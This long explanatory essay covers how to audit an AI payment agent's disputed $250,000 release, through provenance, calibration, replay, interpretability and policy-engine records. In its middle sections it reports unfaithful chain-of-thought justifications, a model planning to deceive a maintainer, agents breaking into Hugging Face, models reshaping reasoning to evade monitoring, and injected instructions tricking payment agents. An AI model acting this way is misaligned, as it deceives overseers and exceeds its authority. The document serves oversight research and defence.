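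When an agent copies a figure from a document into a report, an investigator can find the figure in both places. The $250,000 release is harder to trace because the request to the payment service contains only a seller and an amount. Nothing from the buyer's message would appear in the request, even if the message had caused the release. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, call this implicit control influence and note that it leaves no trace in the data. Their auditing program, NeuroTaint, replaces the suspected source with neutral text and checks whether the action would still have happened.

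NeuroTaint scored 0.928 on a combined measure of missed links and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. Its researchers designed the 400 test scenarios themselves, and the score covers several kinds of influence. Removing a source worked less well in *Cited but Unused* (2026), which tested whether models had relied on passages they were given. There, removal scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Whatever the method, an investigator can test the effect of the buyer's message only if the firm has also kept the rest of the context.

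Even proof of influence would not show that the agent had a good reason to pay. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, separates what influenced a decision from what supports it. For instance, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. If the carrier had scanned the wrong parcel, the scan might fully explain why the agent released the payment without justifying it.

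### Cost and personal data

Storing the text itself takes fairly little space. A context of 6,000 tokens is roughly 24 kilobytes of English, so a firm that made 1,000 releases a day with ten model calls each would store about 240 megabytes daily. The firm could store less by saving each signal once and keeping an ordered list of the signals for every call, since a harness resends much of the same text.

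Searching the material takes more computation. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, dozens of tool calls and thousands of retrieved documents produce a large graph, and a system that checks it before each action may become too slow. One remedy is to keep full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. NeuroTaint avoids the delay by auditing steps after they happen, which takes an average of 0.25 seconds per step.

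Selective recording is difficult because a low-risk task today can supply evidence for a high-risk one later. In one of Cai and colleagues' test cases, an agent stores a confidential forecast on the first day and puts it in a report on the fourth. A tracker that discards its labels at the end of each session cannot connect the two events. Similarly, if the payment agent remembered from a $40 order that this buyer writes "arrived" on receiving goods, that memory could affect a $250,000 release. The firm should record the origin of anything that enters long-term memory, however small the task.

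Personal data is a harder problem than storage. The payment agent's context might include the buyer's address and a long conversation, most of it irrelevant to the delivery. It could also include other people's data. In the first Whisper attack, the agent fetched another customer's payment details into its context, so a complete log would have stored them a second time. Storing each signal separately helps because an investigator can then open the scan and the delivery message without reading everything else.

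Wang and colleagues list auditing that respects privacy among the field's open problems. It is difficult partly because deletion requirements can destroy evidence needed for disputes, which Aviv and colleagues include among their 48 threats. The payments firm could delete the buyer's message and keep only its hash and the random data that protects the message from being guessed. The firm could then verify a copy that the buyer later produced, but if the buyer had also deleted the message, the firm could not recover the words "I see it has arrived" from what it kept.

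## Can a record show how ambiguous evidence was weighed?

The confidence of 0.87 is the only trace in the firm's log entry of how the agent weighed its evidence. Even if the firm had also kept the carrier's scan and the buyer's message word for word, an investigator would still have to find out how the agent got from those two signals to that number, because very different ways of weighing them can produce it.

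### How two signals could add up to 0.87

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each signal

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a signal if the goods arrived divided by its probability if they didn't. The figures that follow are invented. Before any evidence comes in, arrival and non-arrival are equally likely, so the odds are 1. By this point the carrier has a delivery scan for 67% of the parcels that have arrived and, through errors and early scans, for 20% of those that haven't. The scan's ratio is therefore 0.67 ÷ 0.20 = 3.35. Buyers who have their goods write messages like "I see it has arrived" twice as often as buyers who don't, so the message's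 ratio is 2.

1 × 3.35 × 2 = 6.7

probability = 6.7 ÷ (1 + 6.7) = 0.87

The message's ratio has to take the scan into account, though. If the buyer was only repeating the carrier's notice, and the scan triggered that notice, the buyer would have written the same words whether or not the goods had come. The ratio is then 1, the odds stay at 3.35, and the probability is 3.35 ÷ 4.35 = 0.77. That is below the 0.85 in the operations setting, so the agent could not have released the money on its own. A probability of 0.85 requires odds of about 5.7, so the release of the $250,000 depended on whether the message's five ambiguous words justified a ratio of at least 1.7.

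A log with only the final score can't show which reading the agent used, or even that the message affected the score. An agent that gave the message no weight but started from odds of 2, because this seller's parcels usually arrive, would get odds of 2 × 3.35 × 1 = 6.7 and report the same 0.87. If the firm had recorded the starting odds and both ratios, an investigator could have disputed each separately.

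The agent may also not have done this calculation, since a language model can produce "0.87" the way it produces any other text, without multiplying anything. In some systems, a separate verification program generates the score and the agent only reads it. Rav lists the system that generated the score and the agent that interpreted it as separate candidates for responsibility, so the record should at least name the program that produced the number.

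### Is 0.87 a probability at all?

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens, so the goods should have arrived for about 87% of payments scored 0.87. The firm can check this by grouping past releases by score and counting deliveries. If only 150 parcels arrived from 200 releases scored near 0.87, the true rate is about 75% and the agent is overconfident. The firm would learn little from a few dozen releases, because even with 200, chance alone can move the observed rate by about five percentage points either way. It may also miss some failures, because buyers may complain late or never.

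Tests in 2025 gave reasons to distrust the confidence that language models state. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) asked models very difficult academic questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. The models got most of the questions wrong, often with high confidence. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because it excluded questions that leading models could already answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) traced some overconfidence to training that rewards correct answers without penalising misplaced confidence. Adding a penalty for the gap between stated confidence and the actual result improved calibration without reducing accuracy. Calibration thus varies with the model and the task, and exam results are a poor guide to how an agent scores deliveries. The firm would need to measure its own agent's calibration, and measure it again whenever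 it changed the model.

Good calibration still wouldn't show how the agent weighed this evidence. If 87% of parcels have arrived by the time the agent checks, an agent that writes "0.87" every time is perfectly calibrated even though it hasn't used the buyer's message.

### What the model wrote before it acted

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. A line such as "the buyer confirms receipt, which supports the scan" would look like the evidence an investigator needs.

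In April 2025 Anthropic tested whether such text mentions what changed a model's answer. The researchers added hints to test questions. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers and left the hint out. A payment agent could similarly write a sensible paragraph about the carrier's scan when a note from the seller had changed its decision.

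Not everyone agrees that mentioning the hint is the right test. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, in a 2026 conference paper that Exame describes, showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful by other measures. The 25% and 39% figures therefore look too pessimistic as estimates of how much reasoning is false. But if the text never refers to the buyer's message, an investigator will still have difficulty telling whether it mattered.

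Often the firm receives only a provider's summary of the reasoning, like those in OpenClaw's transcripts. For Claude and Gemini, Gruber and Hilgert also found an encrypted representation of the reasoning, which a customer can store but not read. They thought the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash were insightful and comprehensive, but a summary is also model-generated text. It can also be missing. During security tests in July 2026, an agent running on Claude Mythos planned to deceive the maintainer of a real software project. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the model summarising this reasoning apparently refused, and its refusal appeared in place of a passage that investigators would have particularly wanted to read.

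The latest models also need written reasoning less. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports that many of the properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps, while earlier models could manage only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Judging a scan and a one-line message is presumably much easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so a current model could do it without writing down anything relevant.

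Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to alter its reasoning in specified ways, it complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Those figures are for reasoning of roughly a thousand tokens. AISI found that models still struggle to maintain such control over tens of thousands of words, but a payment decision rarely needs that many. Both sets of tests used explicit instructions. Nobody told the payment agent to hide anything, but a seller's note could contain such an instruction.

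Written reasoning is still worth keeping. If the agent wrote "the buyer is probably just repeating the carrier's notice" and then released the money, the firm has a serious problem that no other record would have revealed. Sound written reasoning is weaker evidence, because it doesn't establish that the reasoning led to the payment.

### Asking the agent afterwards

If the firm asks the agent next week why it released the money, the model will generate a new explanation from whatever is in its context window then. Unless the harness saved the reasoning from 14:23:07 and puts it back in the context, the model has no access to it. Its answer would describe how someone might justify the payment given the surviving records, and a model that had no part in the payment could give an equally fluent answer. A human clerk's memory is also unreliable, but the clerk would be recalling a decision they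 took part in.

Fluent explanations can mislead the people who check them. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI of how AI companies review code written by agents. The agent sends its code with its own account of what it did and why, and the researchers warn that even competent reviewers tend to accept the stated intent. They base this warning on methods used in aviation and nuclear safety and have no experiment to support it.

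One test measured the same effect when one model checked another. In a simulated security task, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the logs in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. When it also received the full chain of thought, it missed 51%. Exame notes that OpenAI published neither the number of logs nor a reason for the decline, and that in other experiments reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems they would have missed. Human investigators may react differently, but they could still protect themselves with little effort by examining the scan and the message and forming a view before they open the agent's explanation.

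An agent's later explanation is useful because it gives the firm predictions to test. If the agent says it would have held the payment without the buyer's message, the firm can rerun the decision without the message and check whether the agent holds the payment.

### Running the decision again

Replay means giving the model the same input again, with and without a particular signal. For the $250,000 release, an investigator would:

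1. Restore the exact text the model received before it requested the release, with the same model version, the same settings and saved results for every tool call.
2. Run the model 200 times, with the payment service disconnected, and count the requests to release.
3. Replace the buyer's message with neutral text and run the model another 200 times.
4. Put the message back, remove the scan, and do the same. Then remove both.

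One run of each version would not be enough, because a model usually selects its words partly at random and may decide differently on identical input. Invented results might look like this:

| Signals in the context | Releases in 200 runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scan and message | 176 | 88% |
| Scan only | 62 | 31% |
| Message only | 40 | 20% |
| Neither | 4 | 2% |

With the scan in place, the message raises the release rate by 57 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. This is strong evidence that the model relies on the message in this situation, but it doesn't show how the model interprets the words. The investigator can test that by rewriting them, which gets closer to the disputed judgment than any other method. Suppose the model releases in 90% of runs when the buyer writes "I have the goods in front of me", and in 33% when the buyer writes "The carrier's site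 says it has arrived". The original wording, "I see it has arrived", produced 88%, so the model treats it much as it treats a clear acknowledgement of receipt.

The results describe a tendency, but the dispute concerns a single payment. If the random choices in 100 runs were fixed in advance, 88 runs would end in a release with the message and 31 without it. Even if all 31 are among the 88, the other 57 releases (65% of the 88) needed the message. At the other extreme, the 31 could include all 12 runs that end without a release when the message is present. Then 19 of the 88 releases would have happened anyway, and 69 (78%) needed the message. So there is a 65% to 78% chance that this payment would not have gone out without the message. More runs would make the two release rates more precise but would not close that gap.

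Signals also interact. In the table, the message adds 57 points when the scan is present and only 18 when it is absent, so there is no single correct figure for its influence. One convention, the Shapley value from game theory, averages a signal's effect over every order in which the signals could be added. That gives the message 37.5 points and the scan 48.5, which together make up the whole difference between 2% and 88%. However, these averages don't show that neither signal has much effect alone. If two signals are redundant, so that either would be enough by itself, removing one at a time changes almost nothing, and both wrongly appear irrelevant. Testing every combination solves this for two signals, but ten signals have 1,024 combinations, which would take 204,800 runs at 200 runs each.

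Exact replay may be impossible in practice. Gruber and Hilgert kept constant every variable they could control and still couldn't make OpenClaw behave identically from run to run. Saving the full context and the tool results would remove every cause of variation they identified except the model's randomness. Repeating the run many times makes that randomness measurable but can't recover the random choices of the original run.

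The model may also no longer be available. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation group METR investigated. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR's statement that it could not query the main model involved and that, according to OpenAI, the company's own researchers couldn't either. That was a research model never meant for production, but providers also retire commercial models, and a payment dispute can easily continue after the model is retired. Replaying the decision on a successor would only show how the successor behaves. The firm could run the most important variations for its largest payments straight away and store the results, or negotiate continued access to old versions.

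### Measuring influence and reading internal activity

Context attribution automates much of this. One kind of method hides many random selections of passages, measures how each selection changes the probability of the model's output, and calculates a weight for every passage. Another uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each part of the input. Both can handle a long context with far less computation than testing every combination. But they usually simplify, since one weight per passage can't represent a message that matters only when there is also a scan. Many providers also don't give customers the probabilities or gradients these methods need.

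Other methods examine the model's internal computations. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which encode what it has extracted from the text so far. If the activations at "I see it has arrived" represented a confirmed receipt, that would be evidence that the model had adopted that reading, even if it never wrote it down. The original random choices matter less here because an investigator can run the model over the saved text, including its original output, and obtain nearly the same activations.

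*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating a model's activations into ordinary language. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The pair is trained to rebuild activations accurately, so the description has to carry information about the activation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not write this, and the researchers confirmed their findings by independent methods.

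The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. A description such as "buyer confirms delivery" could be broadly accurate and still include plausible details that were not in the activation. Even an accurate description shows only that the model represented this reading of the evidence. To show that the reading led to the payment, a researcher would have to change the activation and check whether the model still released the payment.

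Researchers disagree about how far such methods can go. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, points out that the methods make errors and that there is no independent record of a model's true reasoning to check them against. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Understanding individual neurons would help, but a payment decision involves a great many at once.

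Lindsey (December 2026), whose team uses these tools in actual investigations, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's inquiries into misbehaving models often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which contextual factors drove its decisions. An investigator of the $250,000 release would have the same questions. Lindsey also called it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. While these methods still need improvement and evaluation, their evidence might support a conclusion that replay had already suggested, but on its own it would be a weak basis for deciding who bears a $250,000 loss. A firm that rents a closed model also couldn't produce this evidence without the provider's help.

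### Taking the weighing out of the model

The firm could avoid much of this difficulty by having ordinary code weigh the evidence. The code would hold the starting odds and a table of likelihood ratios, multiply them and compare the result with the threshold. The model would only assign the buyer's message to a category, such as "acknowledges receipt", "repeats a notice" or "unclear". If the table gave unclear messages a ratio of 1, this payment would have scored 0.77 and gone to a person. Anyone could repeat the calculation years later, even without the original model.

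A fixed rule can't use evidence that nobody planned for. If the buyer had written "I see it has arrived, but the box is empty", a sensible reader would stop the payment, but a rule with three categories might classify the message as "acknowledges receipt". The ratios need data that a new firm won't have, and they can double-count signals that come from the same source. Sellers may learn which signals score well and arrange for them to appear. Some ambiguity remains in the model, because choosing between "acknowledges receipt" and "unclear" is still an interpretation. But that interpretation is now small and visible, and the firm can test it on a thousand old messages that people have already labelled.

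A less restrictive option is to leave the judgment with the agent and require a statement before it acts. The payment service would reject any release request that didn't list the possible readings of each important signal, the one the agent had adopted, and the score under each. For this payment, the statement might be:

- Reading A: the buyer has the goods. Score 0.87.
- Reading B: the buyer has only read the carrier's notice. Score 0.77.
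- Adopted: A. Reason: the buyer had asked about the parcel that morning.

This keeps the agent's flexibility but loses the certainty of a fixed rule. The model writes the statement, so all the doubts about written reasoning apply, and a model may learn to fill in the form with an unlikely alternative that it can easily dismiss. Unlike an explanation requested afterwards, though, the statement commits the agent before anyone knows whether the buyer will complain, and the payment service can act on it. Here the two scores fall on opposite sides of 0.85, so a rule that sends every such case to a person would have stopped the release, whichever reading the agent preferred and whatever its real reasons were. If the statement omitted reading B, a reviewer could identify a clear fault in the record without any theory of how the model works, though the omission would not prove that the model had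 overlooked that reading.

### Would a careful person have read it the same way?

The methods so far all concern why the model released the money. In many disputes, it matters more whether a reasonable person could have read the evidence as the agent did, which is also close to the legal test for a human agent's authority. Rav asks whether a firm's logs would let someone reconstruct the decision a reasonable human would have made from the same signals. This is possible without access to the model, as long as the signals have survived.

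The firm could give the saved scan and conversation to 40 experienced payment clerks who have no stake in the dispute. They should see only what was available at 14:23:07, without the agent's decision, its explanation or the buyer's later complaint, because people who know a delivery failed tend to think the warning signs were obvious. Mixing this case with a dozen ordinary ones would keep the clerks from guessing which payment had gone wrong.

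The clerks should say separately how likely it is that the goods had arrived and whether they would release $250,000 now. A clerk could agree that the probability is 0.87 and still refuse to pay, because a 13% chance that the goods never came means an average loss of $32,500, and a phone call to the buyer would cost almost nothing. For a $40 order, the same clerk might reasonably pay at once. If 30 of the 40 clerks thought the goods had probably arrived but only 4 would have released the money without calling, the agent's reading of the message was defensible, but its decision to pay without calling was not.

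A panel can't set the standard by itself. If 12 of 40 clerks would have paid, a court or an arbitrator still has to decide whether a choice that most professionals would have avoided was reasonable. The clerks' reasons also don't show what the agent's reasons were. An agent could reach a defensible conclusion for a bad reason, such as following an instruction in a seller's note, and letting that agent handle the next payment would be dangerous. The firm therefore needs replay to decide whether to keep the agent running, even though the buyer's claim may depend mostly on how the clerks answer.

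The panel's answers also depend on which version of the evidence the clerks receive. If the harness summarised the chat for the model, the firm should show one group of clerks the original conversation and another the summary. If the second group would pay and the first would not, the fault lies in the summary, and the agent may have weighed what it received reasonably.

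## Which policy applied, and who set it?

The release would have broken the firm's rules if they required a person to check it first, even if forty experienced clerks all agreed with the agent's reading of the buyer's message. An investigator has to find out which of the firm's two conflicting limits the software applied at 14:23:07, the head of payments' $100,000 or the operations staff's $500,000, and who put it there. That requires a policy decision record, which shows the rule and version the system applied, the inputs it used, and the result.

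### What a policy engine writes down

Many companies keep their rules in a policy engine, a program that checks each request against the rules and returns a decision. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source engine that can log every decision it makes. The engine for Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), returns a decision and some diagnostics, which the application can log. The table draws on OPA's *Decision Logs* and the Cedar documentation, but the version number is invented.

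| What an investigator needs | For the $250,000 release | OPA log entry | Cedar response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the rule | "Release up to $500,000 in business hours if confidence exceeds 0.85" | No | No |
| Version of the rules | Version 14 | Yes, as a revision label | No |
| Inputs | Amount, seller, time, score, any approval | Yes, unless the firm masks them | No, the application has to log them |
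| Rules whose conditions were met | The operations rule | Only if the rules carry identifiers or labels | Only those that determined the result |
| Rules whose conditions were not met | Any other rule the engine tested | No | No, though it lists rules that caused an error |
| Result | Allow | Yes | Yes |
| Reason code | "Within automatic limit" | Only if the rule's author adds one to the result | Partly, since it identifies the determining rules |
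| Time | 14:23:07 | Yes | No, the application has to log it |
| Who approved this version | A name and a date | No | No |

Because OPA doesn't list unmet rules, its entry for the release might identify the $500,000 rule and omit the $100,000 review rule. The investigator couldn't tell whether the engine had tested the review rule and found that it didn't apply, or whether nobody had ever loaded it.

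The firm can usually fill this gap later if it has kept its old rules. Each OPA entry includes the revision of the "bundle", the package of rules in force at the time. The investigator can load that bundle, feed in the logged inputs and see the result of every rule. This is much more reliable than rerunning a language model, because the same rules and inputs always give the same result. The replay fails if the firm has deleted the bundle or masked an input that mattered. It can also fail if a rule queried an outside service. OPA can store the service's reply, but drops it when the entry would be too large to upload.

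The revision label is also only as precise as the firm makes it. A published build script from Diamond Light Source, a British research facility, sets the label to the name of the branch or tag being built. A tag such as "v14" normally refers to one set of rules, but a branch called "main" may have contained hundreds of versions. A hash of the rules would identify the exact version.

Neither engine has a standard field for the approver. A firm can have Open Policy Agent (OPA) sign each bundle, but the signing key may belong to an automated build system, in which case the signature doesn't identify who agreed to $500,000. OPA's log can copy labels attached to a rule, so the firm could add the owner's name and the number of an approval document. Anyone who can edit the rule could also edit the label, so the approval document should be stored where they can't change it.

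### How $100,000 became $500,000

Policy drift is the gradual separation of the rules a system enforces from the policy that someone approved. A decision record would show that version 14 allowed the payment. To learn who widened the agent's authority, the investigator needs a change record for the version that introduced the $500,000 limit, with:

- the old and new rules
- who requested the change and who approved it
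- what entitled the approver to make it
- the reason given
- when it took effect

If the change record shows that the head of payments approved the higher limit in March, the $100,000 document was out of date and the payment complied. If an operations manager approved the change, the investigator would check the firm's rules on who may set limits. If one employee both requested and approved it, the firm has a control problem whatever those rules say. Without a change record, the investigator has at best the login of the employee who changed the setting.

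Drift can also happen without anyone editing the rule. In Rav's account, "verified delivery" became a confidence score, but a rule that read "release when delivery is verified" would have kept its wording and perhaps its version number. Replacing the model can have the same effect. If the new model assigns a score of 0.87 where the old one assigned 0.80, more payments exceed the unchanged 0.85 threshold. The firm should therefore record definitions and model versions with the rules that depend on them.

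*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* proposes treating a change to limits with the same care as a payment. A large increase could require more approvers than usual and a waiting period before it took effect. The paper notes that such safeguards prove only that the change was approved with the right keys, not that it was wise.

### What a threshold of 0.85 implies

The figure of 0.85 looks like a technical setting, but it determines how much money the firm is prepared to lose to avoid reviewing payments. Let p be the probability that the goods have arrived, L the loss from a wrong release and c the cost of a review. Assume for now that a wrong release loses the full amount and that a review always catches it. Releasing without review then costs (1 − p) × L on average, while a review costs c. Skipping the review pays only if:

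(1 − p) × L < c, which means p > 1 − c ÷ L

If a review costs $200, the threshold for this payment is 1 − 200 ÷ 250,000 = 0.9992, far above the agent's 0.87. A threshold of 0.85 makes sense for a $250,000 payment only if a review costs 0.15 × $250,000 = $37,500.

| Payment | Threshold if a review costs $200 | Review cost at which 0.85 would be right |
|---|---|---|
| $1,333 | 0.85 | $200 |
| $10,000 | 0.98 | $1,500 |
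| $100,000 | 0.998 | $15,000 |
| $250,000 | 0.9992 | $37,500 |
| $500,000 | 0.9996 | $75,000 |

A threshold of 0.85 would suit payments of about $1,333, but the operations staff applied it to payments up to 375 times as large. No single threshold can be right for both a $10,000 payment and a $500,000 one.

The assumptions favor review, but 0.85 is too low even under less favorable ones. Suppose the firm could recover 60% of the money after a wrong release, and reviewers caught only half of the mistakes. A review would then save an average of $50,000 for each wrong release it examined, and the threshold would be 1 − 200 ÷ 50,000 = 0.996. The firm should also count the cost of delaying honest sellers, but in this example the delay and the reviewer's time together would have to cost thousands of dollars per payment before 0.85 became reasonable.

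A threshold of 0.9992 is hard to use because the firm would need to know that scores this high are accurate. Even after 3,750 such releases without a failure, the firm could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below 0.08%. It is simpler to review every payment this large, as the head of payments' policy required.

Whoever entered the 0.85 threshold accepted an average loss of up to $75,000 on a $500,000 release, perhaps without calculating it. The firm may have had reasons to accept that loss, but someone with the authority to take that risk should have made the decision. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* proposes recording the firm's approved risk appetite (how much loss its governing body will tolerate), with a named owner and a next review date. For this threshold, the firm should also record the assumed loss, the assumed cost of a review and the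 evidence that the scores were accurate.

### What does "verified" mean?

A record of the rule's exact text doesn't help much if nobody defined its terms. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured how much this matters with 156 short scenarios in which an agent could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Ten models agreed with the majority of three human annotators in only 50.6% to 73.4% of scenarios. The annotators themselves agreed only moderately. Their agreement on whether the agent should act at all was 0.543, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

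In separate tests where a written policy specified whether the agent should act or ask, three of the models scored between 97.3% and 100%, averaged over both kinds of case. The annotators were only three computer science students, and the explicit rules were fairly simple. Still, the results suggest that the payments firm would gain more from defining "verified" than from buying a better model.

Telling the agent to ask a person whenever the evidence is unclear may not be enough. Every model in Pochampally's study asked less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause can't be identified from this study. The firm could instead use separate software to hold any payment that lacks a specified piece of evidence.

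Turning a policy into code can also change its meaning. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), teams can write rules for agents in ordinary language, and the product automatically converts them to Cedar code. A gateway then checks each tool request against the Cedar version. The head of payments might approve an English sentence while the gateway enforces a slightly different rule, so the firm should keep both texts and a record of who compared them.

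Cedar's method for settling conflicts shows how much depends on the conversion. Each rule either permits or forbids something. If the conditions of any forbidding rule are met, the engine denies the request. Otherwise it allows the request if the conditions of any permitting rule are met, and denies it if none are. Someone could convert "human review is required above $100,000" in at least two ways:

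- *Forbid releases above $100,000 unless a person has approved them.* The engine denies the $250,000 payment, whatever the operations rule permits.
- *Permit automatic releases up to $100,000.* This rule doesn't cover the payment, but the operations rule permits it, so the engine allows it.

Both look like fair versions of the sentence, but they give opposite results. The first can also fail unexpectedly if the request has no approval field, because the engine then cannot evaluate the condition about approval. Cedar skips any rule that causes an error, so the operations rule would allow the payment. The designers chose this behaviour because otherwise one faulty rule could block every request to a working application. The response does list the error, and a payment service could withhold the money whenever an error is listed.

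### An agent that can only propose

In most of these arrangements, the agent's own software can make payments, and the rules are meant to limit how it uses that power. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, published by researchers at University College London in August 2026, instead starts from an arrangement in which the agent has no standing authority to make payments. The agent can only propose a payment, and a separate program decides whether to grant one-time permission for that exact payment.

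The proposal is a structured request document that the paper calls a "financial action intent". It identifies the agent, its mandate, the policy version, a named human owner and the body that approved the mandate. It also gives the exact asset, amount, recipient and payment route, and the sources and reasoning that the model used.

A deterministic program, with no language model in it, then evaluates the request:

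C(I, G, A, Pᵥ, Q, Sₜ, H) = (τ, r) or (⊥, r)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the payments case |
|---|---|---|
| I | The agent's request | Pay $250,000 to this seller |
| G | Links to the people and approvals behind the agent | The agent's registered identity, its owner and the approved risk appetite |
| A | The active mandate | Permission to release held money |
| Pᵥ | Version v of the policy | The $100,000 or the $500,000 version |
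| Q | A record of the quality of the inputs | Where the scan and the message came from |
| Sₜ | The relevant state of the firm's systems at time t | The money still held for this order |
| H | Any human approval required | None |
| τ or ⊥ | A single-use token, or a refusal | Depends on the policy version |
| r | A reason code | "Human approval missing", for example |

The token works like a ticket for one payment. The software that moves the money checks it again and pays only if four conditions hold:

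Execute(I, t) = 1 ⇔ Verify(τ) = 1 ∧ Bind(τ, h(I)) = 1 ∧ t < t_exp ∧ Unused(n_τ) = 1

The token must be authentic and unexpired, match a hash of this exact request, and have an unused serial number. The software marks the serial number as used in the same step as it accepts the payment, so two copies of the token can't both succeed.

The program would have refused the $250,000 release under the head of payments' policy, because H was empty. If the operations setting had been loaded instead, the program would have issued a token, provided everything else was in order, and the record would show which version had allowed the payment. If anyone had then changed the seller's account number, the hash would not have matched and the payment would have failed.

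The system keeps the model's reasoning, such as "the buyer confirmed receipt", because it may help to diagnose mistakes, but even persuasive reasoning gives the agent no authority. The official explanation is the reason code, which anyone with the same inputs can reproduce. The firm would therefore have a reliable account of why the system allowed the payment, though it may never reliably know why the model proposed it.

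If the program is unavailable, nothing goes out. The paper recommends that firms set up a manual route in advance, with its own approvers and records, since staff might otherwise improvise one during an outage.

### The 48-case test

The researchers tested the design on 48 invented cases, 12 each from treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. Each field had two legitimate cases, nine unauthorized attempts, and one case where the payment was proper but the service was never delivered. The unauthorized attempts included exceeding the allowed amount, using an expired mandate, skipping an approval, changing the recipient after the check and reusing an old authorization.

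Every case ran through three systems. The first let the agent reach the payment software directly. The second checked requests inside the harness, but had no single-use token and didn't confirm that the policy version was current. The third was the full design.

| | Direct agent | Checks inside the harness | Authority-Inference Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized effects accepted | 36 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
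| Legitimate cases accepted | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Cases marked complete although the service never arrived | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Evidence fields filled | 38.5% | 53.8% | 100% |
| Decisions that someone could reconstruct | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

The second system's 20 failures came from five kinds of attack, each of which succeeded in all four fields. Checks inside the harness stopped excessive amounts, wrong assets, expired mandates and missing approvals. They missed outdated policies, injected instructions, reused authorizations and changes to the recipient or the payment route after the check, so a payment could comply with a firm's rule about amounts and still go to the wrong account.

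The test used no live language model. The researchers wrote the attacks and built all three systems, so each result follows from which checks a system contained. The second system's 55.6% failure rate therefore doesn't estimate how often real agents get past their controls. The evidence score has a similar limitation, because the researchers chose the 13 fields and designed their own system to fill them. A filled field can also contain false information. The test does show that the parts work together as described and that the stricter checks didn't block the eight legitimate payments.

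*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) provides better evidence about live models. It replayed 4,371 attacks that people wrote during a public contest to trick a simulated bank's payment agent. Where the policy restricted recipients, 14 models made 140 transfers to forbidden recipients in 76,842 runs without a separate check. With the check, they made none in 69,297 runs, 25,370 of which still included a successful payment. Uchibeke's company makes the check, but others can examine the result in the released data. Uchibeke also warns that a manipulated agent can still make a payment it should never have made, even if the recipient is approved.

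### How Faramesh compares

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a similar boundary between an agent and the systems it acts on. The software first converts differently worded requests for the same action into one standard form, so that an agent can't get a different decision by rephrasing. A deterministic function then takes the action, the policy and the current system state, and returns "permit", "defer" or "deny".

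If the function defers the $250,000 release, a person can review it. Their approval updates the state, and the function evaluates the payment again before any money is released. A manager's approval would not override another rule that forbids the payment, and the log would contain a second decision based on the new state. In tests on one computer, a decision took a median of 2.24 milliseconds.

Each Faramesh record has a sequence number, the policy version, the decision, the time, and hashes of the action, the state and the previous record. Because the record contains only hashes of the action and state, the firm has to keep the originals elsewhere. With the originals, it could run last year's payments through the head of payments' original policy and count how many would have gone to a reviewer. That would measure the drift without running the agent again.

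Unlike the record in Authority-Inference Separation, Faramesh's has no field for the mandate's owner or the policy's approver. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), the specification behind the check in Uchibeke's study, defines an even shorter log entry with the agent, tool, parameters, decision, time and a signature. An investigator of the $250,000 release could see from either record that the system had allowed the payment, but would need the change record to find out who had raised the limit.

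### Who declared the delivery verified?

One could object that this only moves the judgment elsewhere. A deterministic program can check whether a field called "delivery verified" contains "yes", but someone or something has to fill in that field. If the payment agent does, it makes the same doubtful inference as before and the program approves the result. The decision record would then look more authoritative than the firm's original log entry, even though both rest on the same five words from the buyer.

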